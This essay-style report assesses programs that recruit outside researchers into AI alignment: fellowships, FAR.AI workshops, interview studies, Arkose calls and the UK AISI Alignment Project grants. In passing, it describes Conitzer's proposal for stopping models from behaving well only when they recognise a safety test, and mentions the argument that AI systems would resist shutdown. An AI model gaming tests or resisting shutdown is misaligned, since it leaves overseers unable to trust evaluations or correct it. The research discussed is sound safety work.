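Their first example of a career change is an assistant professor of law. One of the fellows, Gabriel Weil, published a paper on using liability law to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. It applies the tools of an old field to a problem that is new for a legal scholar. Some disasters would be so large that no company could pay for the damage or insure against it, so the threat of a lawsuit afterwards is too weak a deterrent. Weil's proposal includes punitive damages, which exceed the harm a victim has suffered, to make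 developers account for those risks earlier.

The 2024 program brought everyone to London for three months, and its fellows were somewhat more senior on average. One was Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto. He worked on singular learning theory, the subject of much of the Sydney program, and derived further terms in its formula for which solution a learner favors. According to PIBBSS, he planned to keep working with researchers in the area and might supervise doctoral students on AI safety. The organizers think he might not have made the move without the fellowship. The two-year mark passed in September 2026, so his publications and students could now be checked.

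Six of the eight mentors who rated the 2024 projects gave them at least 7 out of 10. But the organizers saw a need for more structured support after the fellowship, when a professor returns to a department where perhaps nobody else works on alignment.

Seven months is also a long absence for someone with classes to teach. The Center for AI Safety has since offered a three-month fellowship on AI and society. An associate professor at the University of Georgia School of Law was awarded a place, according to the school's page *Turner, Christian*.

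## Short alignment workshops for established researchers

A professor who can't leave home for three months can usually spare two days, especially if the workshop is held just before or after a conference they already plan to attend. Short workshops may reach senior people who would never apply for a fellowship. But two days leave almost no time to learn a new subject, and the experiments on single meetings showed modest effects on collaboration.

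### From San Francisco to Seoul

The first Alignment Workshop took place in San Francisco on 27 and 28 February 2023. Researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and two universities organized it, and 80 leading machine learning researchers attended. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, opened with a talk on the possibility of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do.

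FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit founded in 2022, now hosts the series. Its *Past Events* lists eight workshops up to July 2026, five of them timed to coincide with a major machine learning conference. FAR.AI reports 160 attendees in *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), over 300 in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) and more than 200 in *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026).

The workshops' audience changed as it grew. The San Francisco workshop brought together prominent machine learning researchers, while the London workshop, on 2 and 3 March 2026, also drew policymakers and practitioners. Of the 34 speakers in London, eight came from Google DeepMind and four from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and most of the others already worked on AI safety or governance too. By then the series seems to have served an established field more than it drew new people into it.

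*Converging technical expertise to tackle AI Alignment* describes the aim of FAR.AI's workshop as helping participants understand the risks from advanced AI and strategies for dealing with them. FAR.AI doesn't promise to change anyone's research agenda. No survey of attendees seems to be public, but there are three testimonials. Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin calls the workshop "the most productive academic event per unit of time" he has attended. The other two are from Yoshua Bengio and from Anca Dragan, who directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Bengio and Dragan had already taken up the subject, and Knox could have found the two days productive without changing his research direction.

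### Looking for people who changed direction

Boaz Barak, the Harvard computer scientist who was at OpenAI by 2025, gave a short talk in San Francisco on what alignment research should focus on. He arrived with a position to argue, so his interest must have begun before the workshop, although the dates alone are consistent with the workshop having drawn him in. Scott Aaronson, who also spoke, was already on leave at OpenAI.

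Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University is the only person who spoke in both San Francisco and London. In 2023 he presented a laboratory on cooperative AI, so he was not a newcomer either. His London talk applied game theory to safety testing. AI models may behave well only when they recognize a safety test, so Conitzer proposed using "imperfect recall," the game theorist's term for a player's forgetting of earlier moves, to make tests indistinguishable from real use.

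Suppose a model carries out 100 tasks, 10 of which are tests, and keeps no memory from one to the next. It gains 1 point by cheating on a real task and loses 20 if it cheats on a test. A model that recognizes the tests will cheat on the other 90 tasks. If it can't tell them apart, cheating is worth

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1

points per task on average, so it does better by behaving well every time. A game theorist can work on this problem without learning a new field.

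As in Sydney, the speaker list is a poor way to find researchers who took up alignment after the workshop. About 55 of the 80 people in San Francisco gave no talk, and anyone who changed fields was more likely to be among them. The organizers could check their later publications.

Anyone judging whether a workshop drew researchers into alignment would need to know what each person was planning beforehand. In *My First AI Safety Workshop*, a newcomer describes the London workshop as a rapid survey of the field and says the one-to-one conversations were the most valuable part. But the newcomer had started changing careers before the workshop, and took it as a sign that "my career transition effort is going somewhere."

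Attitudes were also changing outside the workshops. In *AGI Safety*, FAR.AI's founder, Adam Gleave, recalls when other researchers dismissed anyone who talked about AGI. He sensed some hesitation even during Sutskever's talk in San Francisco, but by the end of that year he described AI as mainstream. A researcher who attended a workshop in February and took up alignment in December may therefore have been responding to this wider change rather than to the workshop.

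Short workshops are cheap enough that a very small effect could justify them. Open Philanthropy recommended $166,500 for the two-day workshop in New Orleans in December 2023. That is about $1,000 to $2,100 per person if 80 to 160 people came, compared with $80,000 for each philosophy fellow. If the grant covered most of the cost and the workshop led one person to work on alignment for years, it cost less per researcher who changed agenda than the fellowship did, even if the fellowship deserves credit for all five philosophers still publishing on AI safety. But nobody could detect an effect of one person in 100 from a list of attendees, several of whom would probably have started working on alignment anyway.

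### One conversation, five months later

The best follow-up data come from interviews that were even shorter than the workshops. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Ninety-two had submitted papers to one of two leading machine learning conferences in 2021, and the other five came by recommendation. Gates presented two arguments for worrying about advanced AI: highly intelligent systems won't pursue exactly what their designers intended, and they will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 called the first argument valid, and 55 called the second valid.

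The invitations did not mention AI safety, so few people can have accepted because they wanted to work on it. However, not many accepted, and Gates thought this had biased the sample toward friendly people.

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Forty-two of them (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take new actions in their work. OpenAI released ChatGPT four months after the follow-up, so it can't have influenced these answers.

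A new action might mean reading a paper or mentioning safety in a lecture, so the share of respondents who changed their agendas because of the interview is probably far below 15%. There was also no comparison group. The sample was young, with an average age of about 31, and 38 of the 97 respondents were doctoral students, while only five were associate or full professors.

Gates also asked some of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were interested but had conditions. Almost all of them said they would need to learn more, or to have a more specific research question or some incentive, which are all terms in the switching rule. Gates concluded that researchers need concrete projects close to what they already do. Many of those who said no felt that the problem wasn't theirs to solve or didn't suit their skills.

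Eleven of the 13 interested researchers answered the follow-up, and none had taken a new action. The 12 people who had taken one had all said no or given no answer when asked about their interest. A result like this would happen by chance about 15% of the time even if interest made no difference, so it doesn't show that interested people do less. But it is a good reason not to judge a workshop by how many people say on the last afternoon that they would like to work on alignment. Asking whether they had changed their minds worked better, because those who said yes during the interview were more likely to report a lasting effect on their beliefs months later (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people).

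### Three hundred more calls

Gates then founded Arkose, a nonprofit that held one-to-one calls with mid-career machine learning professionals. Arkose reports that it spoke to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025, almost always just once, for an average of 37 minutes. The calls covered the risks, research directions near each person's expertise, and specific jobs or grants.

Of the people who gave feedback, 78% said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. But only 52% gave feedback, and they did so immediately after the call. If the call did nothing for the rest, the figure for all participants is about 41%.

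Most of the acceleration that respondents predicted was small. Arkose's *Organizational Updates & Ways to Get Involved*, which covers the first 161 calls, reports that 61.6% of the 86 respondents expected to move up to three months faster and 13.9% expected to gain three to twelve months. Only 3.5%, or three people, predicted a significant change of trajectory.

Arkose closed in 2025 for lack of money. By then, Gates had moved to FAR.AI, the workshops' host, as head of community. Gates already knew how to find out what people did next. In 2022, Gates had followed up with one email containing three yes-or-no questions, then a reminder, and 95% of the recipients answered.

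### A conference for people new to safety

AISI aimed its Alignment Conference more directly at outsiders. *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025) announced an invitation-only meeting in central London from 29 to 31 October 2025. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, wanted more experts in software verification and in theoretical fields such as complexity theory and learning dynamics to work on safety, including people who had never done so. He posted the announcement on a forum for users of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

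*Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, by Edmund Lau and colleagues, describes Irving's keynote at the conference, which FAR.AI helped organize. Irving imagined two worlds. In "Adversaria," alignment is a security problem, because a capable system will find and exploit any gap between what people asked for and what they meant. In "Basinland," training tends to pull a system toward good behavior if it starts close enough, and researchers need to find the right starting region. Nobody knows which world we live in. A cryptographer's habit of planning for the worst case would be especially useful in Adversaria, and a learning theorist's understanding of training would be especially useful in Basinland.

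Irving argued that a few ideas from other disciplines could make a large difference because alignment is such a small field. He estimated that it had received a few thousand person-years of work, concentrated on a handful of approaches. He also thought newcomers may lack well-posed problems, and urged alignment researchers to write problems down in the language of each discipline. Gates's interviewees had asked for the same thing three years earlier.

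Some alignment researchers doubt that theory is the main shortage. At the London workshop in March 2026, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that many theoretical proposals have little connection to how companies train and deploy AI systems. He wanted theorists to make testable predictions and account for computing costs. Irving said that alignment "needs more spherical cows," a physicist's joke about useful oversimplification, but he also wanted to test academic ideas inside AI companies. If Shah is right, a complexity theorist who moves into alignment may find that an elegant theorem about an idealized AI system gets less attention than they hoped.

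### The grants came first

The conference was part of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60 for £27 million, an average of about £450,000 each. The dates rule out the conference as the cause of most of this interest. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* is the source for the deadlines and decision dates below.

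| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Applications open |
| 8 August | Irving announces the conference |
| 10 September | First-stage applications due |
| 15 October | Full applications due |
| 29–31 October | Conference |
| 5–19 November | Planned funding decisions |

First-stage applications closed seven weeks before the conference and full applications two weeks before. Unless AISI moved the deadlines by that much, nothing said at the conference could have affected who applied or what they proposed. The invitation may have prompted a few applications, since it went out a month before the first deadline. The funders also planned to decide after the conference, so a good conversation there could have helped an applicant. But applying may well have led people to attend, since someone who had just written an alignment proposal had a good reason to go.

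### Economists and a physicist

The grantees include senior people from other fields, such as the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who both hold named professorships. They work on mechanism design, which studies how rules and incentives shape behavior, and information design, which studies what each party should know. UK AISI says their project will model how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences and study what the system should remember or deliberately forget. The second topic is close to Conitzer's idea, and economists can start on this work with their existing tools.

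UK AISI doesn't say whether Bergemann or Morris had worked on AI before, so it isn't clear whether the grant brought them to the subject. The institute can probably tell from the applications, since every applicant had to list up to five earlier research outputs relevant to the proposal, by themselves or their collaborators.

Eva Silverstein, a physicist at Stanford, had certainly started earlier. Her project with Surya Ganguli concerns optimizers, the procedures that adjust a neural network's parameters during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a network will reach with today's optimizers, a problem that singular learning theory also tries to solve. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca had developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent. They designed it to follow a known probability distribution, so that researchers could calculate in advance how likely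 it is to reach each kind of solution. The new project will test it at a larger scale and try to steer training toward aligned solutions.

The grant therefore can't have brought Silverstein into machine learning, but it may have turned her existing work there toward alignment. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is another grantee that was already committed to the subject, so not all 60 funded projects came from teams that changed direction.

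### Separating the money from the meeting

A researcher who attended the conference and won a grant could credit either one for moving into alignment research. The grant pays for students and time, which a three-day meeting can't do, but the meeting could supply a collaborator or a better question. A few years later, the organizers of both could count the same researcher in their annual reports.

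What grantees work on after the grant ends will show whether their research agendas have changed. Papers written during the grant won't settle this, because AISI pays monthly, after grantees report on agreed milestones, so they will normally work on alignment for as long as the money lasts.

The application process also included more personal contact than the conference did. AISI assigned every shortlisted applicant a "Research Sponsor," who spent four weeks helping to improve the proposal. The 41 shortlisted applicants who won no grant were due to receive this help too. They make an unusually good comparison group because they had the same interest and contact as the grant winners but no funding.

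Suppose AISI checked all 101 shortlisted teams a year after the grants ended and found these shares still working mainly on alignment (the numbers are invented):

| | Attended the conference | Did not attend |
|---|---|---|
| Funded | 60% | 50% |
| Shortlisted but not funded | 30% | 20% |

The grant would appear to add 30 percentage points and the conference 10. With only 101 teams, each figure would have a margin of error of nearly 20 points, so the grant's effect would stand out but the conference's could be chance. Selection could also explain some of both effects, because reviewers presumably funded the stronger proposals and Irving allocated conference places by fit. AISI could reduce this problem for the grant by comparing teams just above and below the funding line, as Baruffaldi and colleagues did in Switzerland. For the conference, it could compare attendees with invitees who did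 not attend, as in the Dagstuhl study.

FAR.AI has the same difficulty, because it both runs workshops and gives grants. According to its *Grant Program*, it has $12 million from Open Philanthropy for grants and has considered only researchers whom experts nominate. An academic could easily meet a nominator at a workshop.

A second round of the Alignment Project would have provided a simpler test, because AISI could have counted the conference attendees who applied for the first time the next year. AISI promised a new round for summer 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar program is unlikely in 2026, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Anyone the conference persuaded in October 2025 has had to look for money elsewhere and won't appear in AISI's list of grantees.
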